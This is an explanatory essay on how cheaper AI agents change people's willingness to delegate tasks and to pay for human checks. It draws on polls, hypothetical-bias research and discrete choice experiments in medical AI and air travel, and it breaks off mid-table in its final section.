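# How Lower Prices Change People's Willingness to Delegate to AI, and What That Means for Human Oversight

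## What is being measured when people say they would hand a task to a machine?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and carries out a multi-step task for someone, such as comparing flights and buying one, or sorting a company's invoices and paying them. Delegation means letting a machine make a decision or complete a task instead of doing it oneself or giving it to another person. Human oversight means that a person checks, approves, corrects or stops what an automated system does. In surveys, most people say they want AI to stay under human control, but they may choose differently when they have to pay for that control, because a person's attention usually costs more than software. Economists, psychologists and pollsters have studied how people choose between humans and machines, but they use different methods, and their results are hard to compare without knowing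 what each method measures.

Delegation and oversight are separate choices, though people often talk about both as "trusting AI". A traveler who asks an agent to book a flight can let it search, compare fares and fill in her details, but require it to stop before paying so that she can check the dates and the price. She has then delegated nearly the whole task while overseeing the step where a mistake would do the most harm. Or she can hand over her card number and let the agent pay. In both cases, she would answer yes if a pollster asked whether she would let AI book her flight. The two choices also affect each other. People trust AI considerably more when they can override its decisions or opt out of them, according to *Not all AI is created equal*, an account of a large review of consumer research by the business school Esade. Someone who tells a pollster she would use an agent may therefore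 be assuming that she could stop it.

### What the polls show

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran in late September 2026. In the poll, 64% said AI is developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace is about right. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say the pace is too fast. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, with little difference between the parties.

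In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Roser (2026) cites this result in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, which also compares five surveys with random samples. In all five, more people leaned negative than positive, but the size of the gap depended on the wording. Many people chose a middle answer when pollsters offered one. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the answer in between.

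These figures do not represent worldwide opinion. Gallup found more adults positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, 2026). Worry also does not keep people from using the technology. Gallup's researchers found that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern they called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026).

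None of these polls told respondents what keeping AI under human control would require of them, such as a higher fare or a longer wait for a loan, and respondents gave up nothing by saying they wanted it. The 64% measures worry, and we can't infer from it how many people would pay a surcharge for a human. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview for the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly warns that neither thoughts nor feelings translate directly into how people act. The vast majority of the roughly 1,800 survey questions in its database concern what people know or believe about AI.

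### Aversion and appreciation

Experiments that compare a human's judgment with a machine's come closer to measuring a choice. Some find algorithm aversion, a preference for a human's judgment even when the algorithm does at least as well. Others find algorithm appreciation, a preference for the algorithm. MIT's *How we really judge AI* cites an influential 2015 paper, which found that people forgive an AI's errors less readily than a person's, and a well-known 2019 paper, which found that people preferred advice from an AI. To reconcile these findings, the management scholar Lu and his co-authors pooled 163 studies. They concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for the decision to fit them personally, and that they otherwise prefer the human. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting as examples of appreciation.

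People's average aversion to AI is small. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analyzed 440 experimental effects from 76,142 people and found an average of d = −0.21, which means responses to AI were less favorable by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Robots drew the most negative responses, and people were warier in transportation and public safety than in business. In the most recent years, the average came close to zero. If that is right, many people start near indifference, and a modest difference in price could decide whether they hand a task to AI. The average does not show that it would, because it does not measure what people would pay.

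### Four meanings of "cost"

Cost framing means describing a choice in a way that shows the machine's lower price or how much more a human costs. For example, a questionnaire might say that a travel company charges $30 for a booking by a member of staff and $10 for a booking by an AI agent, then ask people which they would choose. Respondents see these prices but don't pay them.

A price incentive, by contrast, is an actual difference in what the chooser pays or earns. The company's customers pay either $30 or $10. In a laboratory, the experimenter can give participants $30 and let them keep whatever they do not spend. In both cases, a person who insists on a human gives up $20.

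The same $20 can also appear as a gain or as a loss. The company may advertise a fee of $30 and take $20 off for anyone who accepts the agent, or it may advertise $10 and add a $20 surcharge for a human. Either way, the agent costs $10 and a human costs $30. But psychologists have often found that people mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, so the surcharge might well push more of them toward the machine than the discount does. A researcher who varies only this wording is measuring the effect of how a price is presented, which shows little about how people would react if the price itself changed.

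A human check also takes money or time. A customer who has already accepted the agent may face a $5 fee to have a staff member look over the booking before the payment goes through, or she might spend ten minutes checking it herself. A cheaper agent makes delegation more attractive but doesn't change the fee or the time the check takes. So an experiment in which people give up a human travel agent to save $20 is evidence about delegation, but it doesn't show whether the same people would refuse to pay $5 for oversight.

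### What people say and what they pay

People who say they would hand a task to a machine are reporting a stated preference, which may differ from the revealed preference shown by their actual choices. Economists express both in money as willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for something, such as a human reviewer. Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay or do and what they pay or do when the choice has real consequences.

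The most a buyer would pay is hard to measure because she normally has a reason to understate it. One common solution is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery. The participant states the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If her figure is at least as high as the drawn price, she must buy at the drawn price; if it is lower, she cannot buy. Her best course is therefore to state her true maximum. Suppose a human check is worth $12 to her. If she claims $20 and the draw is $15, she has to pay $15 for something worth $12. If she claims $8 and the draw is $10, she misses the chance to buy it for $10.

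*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covers 77 studies in which researchers measured both stated and real willingness to pay for the same product. On average the stated figure was 21% too high, so someone who would really pay $10 says about $12. The gap was wider for expensive products. It was also about ten percentage points wider when researchers inferred willingness to pay from choices among products than when they asked for it directly, which goes against the usual view in marketing. That result matters for discrete choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features and researchers infer from those choices what people would pay for each feature.

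The estimate of 21% is for ordinary consumer goods and is at the low end of published estimates. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2003) reports that many economists long believed people overstate values by a factor of two or three. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviews meta-analyses in which the factor ranges from 1.2 to 3.13. Some of this variation seems to depend on the kind of good. In one experiment described in the review, people overstated how much they would give to a wildlife campaign but showed no significant bias for a voucher they would keep themselves. The experimenters suggested that people enjoy presenting themselves as generous. Human oversight of AI resembles both goods, because it protects the person who buys it and is also a cause that a decent citizen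 might be expected to support.

The size of the error also depends on what is being measured. Several studies in the review found large errors in estimates of whether people would buy at all, and much smaller ones in estimates of how they traded one feature against another. Shoppers in a hypothetical survey about steak, for example, overstated how likely they were to buy any but were about right on how much more they would pay for a better cut. A survey on AI might similarly exaggerate the number of people who would pay for a human reviewer and still give a fair idea of how much more they value an expert reviewer than a novice.

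### Why the bias could run either way

Most research on hypothetical bias is about people who overstate what they would do. But Haghani and colleagues define the bias as a deviation in either direction, which is the safer definition for a choice between a human and a machine.

People may overstate their fears in a questionnaire, where they lose nothing by asking for a human and look careful for doing so. Two experiments in the review point this way, although neither involved AI. In a study of food choices, information about health risks had more influence on people who were choosing hypothetically, while information about taste had more influence on those who had to buy and eat the food. In another, people could keep money by letting someone else receive a painful electric shock, and they kept more of it when the money and the shocks were real. A third experiment points the other way, since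 people cheated less on a math task than they had predicted. The research on aversion to AI is consistent with overstated fears, as Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies.

But people may also overstate how sensitive they are to price. Haghani and colleagues explain in the second part of their review that respondents have a motive to do this if they think a company is using the survey to set its prices. A traveler who suspects that her answers will decide the fee for a human agent has reason to say she would never pay it. People who are calm when they answer a survey also tend to underestimate how they will feel in the real situation, which psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap. In one experiment, participants paid more to avoid eating something unpleasant when the choice was real than when they only imagined it. Studies of travel time often also find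 that hypothetical answers understate real values. In one, the value of avoiding a delay was only 70% as high in a hypothetical survey as in a laboratory where participants had to sit through it. Paying for a human check resembles these cases because the buyer wants to avoid a bad outcome. She may reject a fee in a survey that she would gladly pay when an AI agent is about to move her savings.

These studies don't show how large either effect is for AI agents. Even for self-driving cars, where researchers have run a great many surveys of willingness to pay, Haghani and colleagues thought it unclear how the usual methods could test the answers. The benchmark for "real" behavior is also often limited. Most tests compare a survey with an experiment in which some choices carry a payment, and only seven used observations of everyday behavior. The bias was negligible in seven of the ten health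 studies in the review.

Still, we can guess from this pattern where each error is more likely. A person asked in a poll whether AI should stay under human control is in much the same position as the donor to the wildlife campaign, and probably overstates what she would give up for that control. A customer deciding whether an agent may pay from her own account is closer to the commuter stuck in traffic, and a survey could easily underestimate what she would spend on checking the payment.

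## How much do survey answers change when the machine is described as cheaper?

The polls described above left out price. One way to measure its effect is to ask people about a machine, then describe it as cheaper and ask again. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School did nearly that in *Performance or Principle* (2025), a survey of 2,357 US adults about AI doing the work of 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first considering AI as it then was, then imagining AI that did the job better than a person and at a lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%.

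These are percentages of occupations, so they don't measure how many people changed their minds. An occupation counts as supported once its ratings pass a cutoff, so the increase could come from large shifts in opinion about some occupations or from small shifts about many that were already close to the cutoff.

Better and cheaper AI persuaded people to accept automation in occupations such as clerk, transportation planner and data entry keyer, but not in others such as clergy, childcare worker and therapist. Friis and Riley had also built a scale to measure moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits. The Poznań University of Economics and Business reports in *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* that about 12% of occupations provoked this feeling, including artists, athletes and funeral directors. Since 42% of occupations still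 lacked support in the second round, there must be many, perhaps 30% of the total, where people have no deep moral objection but still don't want a better, cheaper machine to take over.

### Better and cheaper at once

For the second rating, respondents considered an AI that was both better and cheaper. A respondent who came to accept an AI transportation planner may have done so because of the better planning, the lower cost, or both. Friis and Riley concluded that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is, but they counted cost as part of performance, along with accuracy, reliability and speed. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a lower cost has any effect by itself.

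The lower cost also didn't necessarily mean a lower price for the respondent. An insurer that replaces its clerks with software may cut its premiums or keep the savings. And people who approve of automating an occupation may not be willing to delegate to the machine themselves. Someone may be content for an AI to do other people's tax returns but not their own.

The order of the questions may also have inflated the change in answers. Everyone rated current AI first and improved AI second, so participants could see what had changed and may have felt they ought to respond to it. Showing each description to a separate group would have avoided this. "Current AI" meant the systems of 2025. People answering the same question now would have stronger systems in mind, so some of the change that Friis and Riley found may already have happened.

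### Expected savings and trust

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked specifically about AI agents and measured expected savings separately from trust. Each of the 289 US adults in their study considered nine tasks, one drawn at random from each of nine areas of life such as travel, personal finance and mental health. In total, they gave 2,601 ratings of 45 tasks. Participants imagined that an AI could do the whole task and said how much of it they would want the AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). They also rated, among other things, how much they trusted the agent, how much money they expected it to save them, and how much they worried about their personal data.

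The researchers then estimated how the amount people would hand over changed with each rating when the other ratings stayed the same:

| One point more of | Change in the amount handed over (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | +0.473 |
| Wanting the AI to take the lead | +0.200 |
| Expected savings | +0.074 |
| Expected extra expenses | +0.031 (not significant) |
| Privacy concern | +0.003 (not significant) |
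| Worry that life would become less fulfilling | −0.077 |

All these ratings used five-point scales, so the coefficients are roughly comparable. Someone who expected large savings would rate their willingness to delegate about 0.3 points higher than someone who expected none. The equivalent difference for trust is about 1.9 points, nearly half the scale. A one-point increase in worry about a duller life was enough to offset a one-point increase in expected savings.

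The gap between the effects of savings and trust depends somewhat on the model. Wheeler and colleagues also ran a version that treated the five answers as ordered steps and left out respondents' backgrounds. In that version, each additional point of expected savings multiplied the odds of a higher answer by 1.36, and each additional point of trust multiplied them by 3.03. On a logarithmic scale, savings had a little over a quarter of the effect of trust, compared with about a sixth in the first model. The models also controlled for how far people wanted the AI to take the lead, which is close to what the researchers were trying to explain. If savings make people happier to let the AI lead, the estimates for savings leave out part of their effect.

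The privacy figure also needs careful reading, because people weren't indifferent to what happened to their data. Their concern varied a good deal and was highest for mental health and personal finance. A person who worries about her data probably trusts the agent less, and the effect of that worry would then appear in the model as an effect of trust.

More fundamentally, the study did not vary prices. It found that people who expected savings wanted more automation, but this is a correlation, and people who like automation may also be quicker to believe that it will save them money. The answers about extra expenses hint at a problem of this kind. If respondents had been weighing costs, those who expected an agent to add to their expenses should have wanted less automation, but they did not. Among people willing to pay something for a task, those who expected extra expenses offered more.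 They may have been thinking of the tasks that mattered most to them, or of tasks that are expensive to do well.

Demand for automation did not always match willingness to pay. Travel had the highest average demand of the nine areas, but the median participant would pay only $5 to automate a travel task, compared with $15 for a work task. Across all tasks the median was $10, and 29% of the answers were zero. Because the payments were hypothetical, respondents had little reason to keep their answers realistic, and one entered $200,000.

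The sample viewed AI more favorably than the public does. Wheeler and colleagues recruited only people who had used AI before, and 62% had a positive or very positive attitude toward it. More than half used language models at least daily. Such people may be more alert to savings than others, or they may be less alert because they already trust the product.

Participants who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly included a power to review, approve or override what it did. One participant, for example, wanted an agent to find times for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". The researchers had not asked about oversight at this point, so 8.8% is the share of answers in which people thought to mention it, and many of the others may have taken it for granted. Two-thirds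 of the answers described an AI that helps or works alongside the person, and when participants rated their trust directly, they rated a human-AI team (3.43 out of 5) well above an AI agent alone (3.02). Still, people who don't think of oversight when they describe the service they want may not notice when a cheaper service leaves it out.

### When only the money changes

*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most participants saw four tables, each describing what happened after a manufacturer introduced a new labor-saving technology. The tables gave the price of the product, the number of high-skilled and low-skilled workers, and the wages of both groups. A computer drew each of these values at random, so that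 the effect of price could be separated from the effects of the others. For example, the price of a $25,000 car might stay the same or fall to $20,000 or $12,500. After each table, participants rated how far they agreed that the company's decision was fair, from 1 to 5.

Because the values were random, tables with a price cut did not differ systematically from the others in jobs or wages, so any difference in the average answer is an effect of the price. The average fairness rating was 3.19 when the price stayed the same and 3.52 when it fell by half. Price affected people's judgments more than any other feature, including the number of workers who lost their jobs. It made no difference whether the company produced cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines.

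This is the best evidence so far that a lower price by itself makes people think better of automation. But halving the price raised the average by only a third of a point, from just above neutral to about midway between neutral and mild agreement. When Magistro and colleagues combined the largest price cut with the best employment outcomes, the average was still only 3.60, compared with 3.09 for the worst combination.

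Two smaller groups in the same experiment read a short text instead of the tables. People who read only about lost jobs and lower wages gave the decision an average of 3.23. The other group read, in general terms, that some workers would lose their jobs, others would find new ones, and prices could fall. They gave it 3.68, well above the average of 3.37 among people who saw figures. The text changed several things at once, so we can't attribute the difference to price. But people seem to have imagined better terms than those in the tables, and they might do the same when a company promises "lower prices" without giving a figure.

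The three groups still gave much the same support to eight government policies, including retraining, a basic income and a tax on automation. People can evidently come to see a company's decision as fairer without changing their views on regulation. If the same is true of human oversight, which was not among the policies, people who grow comfortable with cheap AI could keep telling pollsters that they want AI under human control.

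However, the study measured perceived fairness, not willingness to delegate. Someone who buys a cheaper car built by robots gets the same car and doesn't hand over any of her own decisions. A customer who uses a cheap AI agent risks it getting her booking or taxes wrong, so a price cut that makes a factory's use of robots seem fair may not be enough to make her delegate.

For workers, the financial benefit of a machine comes through their pay. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries and gave them all the same description of an imaginary technology called Alpha. The survey told one group only that the employer would provide Alpha, a second that workers could give input on how best to use it, and a third that workers would receive a bonus if it made them more productive. Workers then predicted how Alpha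 would affect their jobs.

The bonus raised the average prediction by 0.05 on a five-point scale. Offering people a say in how the technology was used did not raise it; the estimate was −0.03 and not significant. The contrast suggests that people may value control over machines less than some expect, but both numbers are very small. The bonus moved opinions by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which the researchers could detect because each group had about 3,000 people. Armstrong and colleagues also suspected that their offer of input was too weak, since participants only read a sentence about it. Workers who felt valued by their real employers were more positive about automation, so having a say may matter when people believe the offer is real. A bonus is also a payment for working with a machine, so the result is at best indirect evidence about customers who could save money by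 choosing one. Amazon, which uses many robots in its warehouses, sponsored the survey, but the researchers designed and analyzed it independently.

The outcomes in these studies differ too much for a strict comparison. Friis and Riley found the one dramatic change, but they improved the machine as well as lowering its cost. When researchers varied only the cost, answers shifted modestly in the expected direction.

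### Passengers who would not board

Air travel challenges the idea that people will accept a machine once it is cheap enough. In 2017 the investment bank UBS surveyed 8,000 air passengers, and 54% said they would not board a remote-controlled plane, as Nusca (2017) reported in *1 in 2 People Say They Won’t Fly In a Fully Automated Aircraft*. UBS estimated that pilotless planes could save airlines up to $35 billion a year, mostly on highly skilled staff, but concluded that passengers would not fly in them at that time even if tickets cost less.

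Nusca gives 54% as the share who refused, though it is sometimes taken to be the share who would refuse at a lower fare. He reports the point about ticket prices separately, without a figure. The saving was also modest, since UBS thought US fares might fall by about a tenth, which would take a $300 ticket to $270. Saving $30 probably wouldn't change the minds of many people who were afraid of a pilotless plane, and their refusal doesn't tell us what they would do for $150. It does suggest that a discount can be too small to persuade them. A passenger on a pilotless plane can't correct a mistake or get off, and it is hard to put a price on the loss if something goes wrong.

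Attitudes may have softened since then, at least among young people. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025), a Kingston University London study, found that only 23% of 312 passengers were willing to fly without a pilot. When the same people were asked to suppose that pilotless aircraft had a better safety record than piloted ones, 47% said they would be likely to fly and another 31% highly likely. The researchers recruited participants online and through social media, and 93% were between 18 and 34, so the results don't represent air travelers in general. The wording of the two questions may also explain part of the difference.

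Even so, the change was large, and it came from safety, with no discount offered. That fits the weight of trust in Wheeler and colleagues' results, and it suggests that in a dangerous setting, people's willingness to delegate may depend more on the machine being better than on it being cheaper. Price could still matter a great deal once people regard the machine as safe. If 78% of passengers would be content to fly either way, a fare that is 10% lower might decide which plane they choose. The same study surveyed 15 professional pilots, of whom 14 agreed that automation improves safety and 12 opposed removing the human pilot. These pilots have jobs to protect, but their two answers are consistent, because someone can think that a machine makes flying safer and still want a person there for the emergency it can't handle.

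### A survey that isolates cost

To measure how a lower price affects people's willingness to let an AI agent book a trip, a researcher could randomly assign participants to four groups and tell them all that a human travel agent charges $30. The first group reads that the AI agent also charges $30 and makes as many mistakes as the human. The second group reads that the AI is equally accurate but charges $10. The third reads that it charges $30 but makes half as many mistakes, and the fourth reads that it charges $10 and makes half as many mistakes. Everyone then chooses between the human and the AI.

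Friis and Riley's comparison is like comparing the first group with the fourth. Suppose 30% choose the AI in the first group and 58% in the fourth. If 33% choose it when it is only cheaper and 55% when it is only more accurate, then accuracy explains nearly all of the change. If those two figures are swapped, price does. If both are 30%, neither improvement raises the share alone, but the two together do. All three patterns produce the same overall rise, but they would lead to very different forecasts for a market in which AI becomes cheaper faster than it becomes reliable.

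To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% at the usual level of significance, a researcher needs about 1,400 people in each of the two groups. She should also ask participants afterwards how reliable they believed each option to be. People often take a low price as a sign of low quality, so a respondent who reads "$10" may doubt the stated accuracy and react to that doubt as well as to the price. Testing several discounts would be better than testing one, because a 10% saving and a 70% saving may affect answers quite differently. Choice experiments that include a price are designed to measure this.

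The researcher has to ask about oversight separately. After participants choose the AI agent, she could offer them a human check of the booking before the payment goes through, at a fee of $0, $2, $5 or $10, drawn at random and independently of the agent's price. The answers at $0 would show how many people want the check when it is free, which is roughly what polls about human control measure. The answers at higher fees would show how many still want it when they have to pay. Comparing people who saw a $10 agent with people who saw a $30 one would show whether a cheaper agent makes customers less willing to pay for a check, perhaps because a $5 fee looks larger beside $10 than beside $30.

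## How large a discount do people want before they give up the human?

The survey outlined above would test only a few prices. A discrete choice experiment tests many prices, along with accuracy, waiting time and other features, so it can show the discount at which people on average like the machine as much as the human. Health researchers have used the method to study AI since about 2021, asking patients and the public to choose between doctors, AI systems and combinations of the two.

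### From choices to prices

The researchers first pick a few attributes (the features that differ between options) and several levels for each. *Patients' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Applications Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis* (2021), a study of 428 people in China, used six attributes: who makes the diagnosis, its accuracy, its price, the wait before it, how long it takes, and whether the patient gets follow-up care. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% and price from ¥0 to ¥250. The levels allow 3,240 combinations, too many to show anyone, so software selected a balanced set and each participant made seven choices.

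In one choice, Doctor A was an AI that was right 80% of the time, charged ¥150, had no queue and offered no follow-up. Doctor B was a human clinician who was right 60% of the time, charged ¥200, had a 20-minute queue and offered follow-up. Participants could also choose neither. A person who picked Doctor A might have chosen it for the accuracy, the price or the shorter wait, and researchers can't tell which from one answer. But the features vary independently from one choice to the next, so researchers can estimate the effect of each from nearly 3,000 answers.

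They usually do this with a logit model. The model gives each level a coefficient, a number for how much that level adds to an option's appeal, and an option's score is the sum of its coefficients. People also have reasons that researchers can't observe, so the model treats part of the appeal as random. In the standard version, the share of people who choose the first of two options is:

share choosing option 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

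If two options have equal scores, a participant has a 50% chance of choosing either one, and if one option leads by one point, the chance of choosing it is 73%. A computer searches for the coefficients that make the participants' answers most probable.

In the Chinese study, the coefficients add up to −0.44 for Doctor A, the AI, and −0.58 for Doctor B, so about 54% of the people who choose one of them should choose the AI. Participants preferred a clinician (−0.07) to an AI working alone (−0.30), but raising accuracy from 60% to 80% added 0.73, more than three times that difference. If both doctors had been right 80% of the time, about 36% would have chosen the AI.

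Willingness to pay follows from the same coefficients. When price enters the model as a number, its coefficient gives the appeal an option loses with each extra dollar or yuan. A feature is worth the price increase that exactly cancels its benefit:

willingness to pay = −(coefficient of the feature) / (coefficient of cost)

*Preferences of Patients With Tuberculosis for AI-Assisted Remote Health Management* (Xu, Fu and Wang, 2025) used this formula in a study of 203 patients in China's Hubei province. The coefficient was 0.8326 for having a physician rather than an AI run follow-up care, and −0.0315 for each yuan of monthly cost. Dividing the first by the size of the second gives a discount of ¥26.43 a month, or about $7 after adjusting for the difference in living costs.

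### How the human can lose most of the market

In an invented example, people choose between a human adviser and an AI. The human has a coefficient of 0.7 and each dollar of cost has a coefficient of −0.007, so the average person would pay up to $100 more for the human. At equal prices, the human leads by 0.7 points and 67% of people choose the human. When the AI is $100 cheaper, the lead disappears and the share falls to 50%. When it is $200 cheaper, the human trails by 0.7 points and the share falls to 33%.

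In this example, a pollster who didn't mention price would find a two-to-one majority for the human, while a company selling the AI at a $200 discount would win two-thirds of the customers. Both results would be correct, because the discount changes which one people choose without making them like humans any less.

People also differ in how large a discount they want before they give up the human. In the example, a third of customers choose the AI when it saves them nothing, half choose it at a $100 discount, and the discount would have to reach about $414 for nine in ten to choose it.

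Market shares are harder to predict than willingness to pay. When participants answer carelessly, all the coefficients shrink together. If both halved, to 0.35 and −0.0035, willingness to pay would still be $100, but the predicted share choosing the human at a $200 discount would rise from 33% to 41%. Buyers who are more careful than survey participants may therefore respond more sharply to price than a survey suggests.

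### What patients would pay

The invented coefficients are close to real ones. *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations* (Yim, Chung and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ISPOR Europe health economics conference in November, reports an experiment with 713 Hong Kong adults. The coefficient for an AI-only consultation, relative to a human clinician, was between −0.56 and −0.82, depending on the medical specialty. In a simple logit model, that means 64% to 69% of people would choose the human if everything else were equal. Participants valued the AI-only consultation at US$66.90 to US$157.90 less than the human one. They placed consultations that combined AI and a human between the two.

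People were more averse to AI when the medical risk was higher. Their sensitivity to price must also have varied, because the largest dollar value is 2.4 times the smallest, while the largest coefficient is only about 1.5 times the smallest. Diagnostic accuracy still influenced choices more than any other factor, including who gave the consultation.

Yim and colleagues also sorted participants into pragmatic, performance-oriented and AI-averse groups, and found that the averse group had the highest AI literacy. This counts against the idea that people want a human only because they don't understand the technology, but it doesn't show that learning about AI causes aversion, since people who know more about AI may differ in other ways, such as income. Among the tuberculosis patients, those with more education were less keen on having a physician involved.

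The tuberculosis study by Xu and colleagues separates oversight from delegation. In the AI service, AI did most of the work and health workers stepped in only when necessary. Another version added a routine check, in which health workers confirmed the AI's results and gave guidance. In the physician's version, health workers made the decisions and used AI only to analyze data. Patients would pay ¥23.01 a month for the version with the check, and only about ¥3 more for the physician's version. The margin of error on each figure is about ¥10, so the ¥3 difference could be due to chance. These patients seem to have mostly wanted a person to check the AI's work, which should take less of a physician's time than doing the whole job.

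These amounts are rough estimates. The experiment didn't include accuracy, so patients may have been paying for a physician because they assumed one would make fewer mistakes. Patients also differed greatly in how they responded to cost. If their preferences followed a bell curve, as researchers usually assume, about one patient in nine would have preferred the AI service to the physician. The same assumption implies a quarter of patients preferred to pay more, which is hard to believe unless they took a high price as a sign of quality.

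Published estimates can also be wrong. *Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Clinicians Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Liu, Tsang and colleagues, 2021) compared 528 people surveyed in 2017 with 528 similar people surveyed in 2020, and reported that the amount people would pay to have an AI work alongside their clinician fell from ¥13.99 to ¥0.79. Yet the coefficients behind those amounts hardly changed. Dividing the benefit of adding the AI by the average effect of a yuan across the full price range gives roughly ¥140 in 2017 and ¥116 in 2020. By the same calculation, having a clinician rather than an AI alone was worth about ¥14 in 2017 and ¥74 in 2020. So people may have become warier of AI on its own, although Liu and colleagues concluded that the pandemic had not affected preferences.

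### When the average fits hardly anyone

Breast cancer screening is free in Australia, so *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) measured the discount in waiting time instead of money. Two specialists currently read each mammogram, and results take about two weeks. The 802 participants, all eligible for screening, would accept an AI in place of one specialist if they got their results 10 days sooner. To accept an AI alone, they would want results 39 days sooner. That is longer than the whole wait, so faster results could not persuade the average participant to give up both specialists.

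But few participants were close to that average. Pearce and colleagues found one group, 40% of the sample, that cared most about accuracy. Judging by its coefficients, this group would have given up the human reader for a wait about two days shorter. Another group, 42% of the sample, would have needed a wait about 106 days shorter. The remaining 18% objected most strongly to an AI owned by a foreign company. The estimates for this group are too erratic to interpret, since they imply that it preferred a less accurate AI.

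In a market divided this way, unlike in the invented example, a small discount would win over the first group almost at once, but further discounts would have little effect until they became very large. A company that saw its first customers switch quickly could easily overestimate how many would follow.

After each choice, Pearce and colleagues also asked participants whether they would be screened if the program they had just picked were introduced, and 12% said no every time. Among people who had been screened before, the model predicted that replacing one specialist with an AI would reduce participation by 5.3%, compared with giving both specialists the AI's results. Introducing AI at about its current accuracy, rather than waiting until it outperformed all radiologists, would reduce participation by 21.9%, though the estimate of current accuracy came from a 2019 study and is out of date.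 People who reject a cheap AI may therefore go without the service if the human is no longer available.

Only 21% of participants knew before the experiment that two specialists read each mammogram. Most were valuing a safeguard they had just heard of, and they might not have noticed its removal outside the experiment.

### Accuracy usually matters more than the human

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 discrete choice experiments on medical AI, covering 30 uses such as diagnosing heart disease and screening for skin cancer. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important attribute in 17 of the 30, and cost was the most important in four. The comparison is slightly biased against cost, because 11 of the 27 studies left it out. But two of the four experiments in which cost came first left out effectiveness.

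These rankings also depend on the levels that researchers choose. As Zhang and colleagues point out, accuracy will look more important than diagnosis time if accuracy varies from 60% to 100% and diagnosis time varies only from 0 to 30 minutes. The tuberculosis study has the same problem, because its prices went up to ¥50 a month. Cost accounted for 39% of the total weight and the choice of provider for 21%. If the highest price had been ¥25, the same coefficients would have put the provider first.

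Eight of the studies reported willingness to pay in money. The amounts vary so much that an average would be meaningless:

- Australians would pay US$79 for radiotherapy in which AI assisted the staff instead of working autonomously. They would pay only US$2 to be asked for consent before an AI used their data.
- Young adults in China would pay ¥24 (about US$3) for medication advice that was entirely specific to their symptoms, compared with advice that was 60% specific.
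- South Koreans would pay US$2.31 a month for a mental health chatbot that showed emotion.
- German radiologists would pay €5.16 for an AI tool that saved them a lot of time.
- In a Dutch study of an app for trauma care, the highest value was €22,496 a year, for including patients' own reports of their recovery.

The radiotherapy figure comes closest to a price for human oversight, and it was the highest value in its study. In a separate experiment, professionals in the same field valued keeping the AI in an assistive role at 32 minutes of their time and maintaining current accuracy at 111 minutes. People who work with the technology evidently value human control too, but they care more about accurate treatment plans.

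Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, compared a human check directly with other safeguards. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph, then had them choose between pairs of visits. The researchers varied each feature at random and measured how much it raised the chance that people would choose a visit:

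| Feature of the visit | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist (compared with worse than a general practitioner) | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data (compared with no information) | 11.9 |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | 11.1 |
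| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

A clinician's presence mattered more than any one form of approval, but less than specialist-level performance. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic might together outweigh a clinician's presence, but the experiment could not test combinations. Testing them would be useful because a developer can spread the cost of certification over every patient, while a clinician has to be paid for each visit.

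Bracic and colleagues told participants that all the visits cost the same, and people still chose about 41% of the visits without a clinician, compared with about 59% of those with one. So a sizable minority were willing to give up a clinician who added nothing to the price, usually for a better AI. That minority would presumably have been larger if the clinician had added $50 to the bill.

### Who can afford the human

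A discount means more to someone with less money. The invented example can show how much this matters if everyone likes the human equally (0.7) but some people are twice as sensitive to price as the average customer and others half as sensitive:

| Discount on the AI | Very price-sensitive (would pay $50 for the human) | Average (would pay $100) | Less price-sensitive (would pay $200) |
|---|---|---|---|
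| $0 | 67% choose the human | 67% | 67% |
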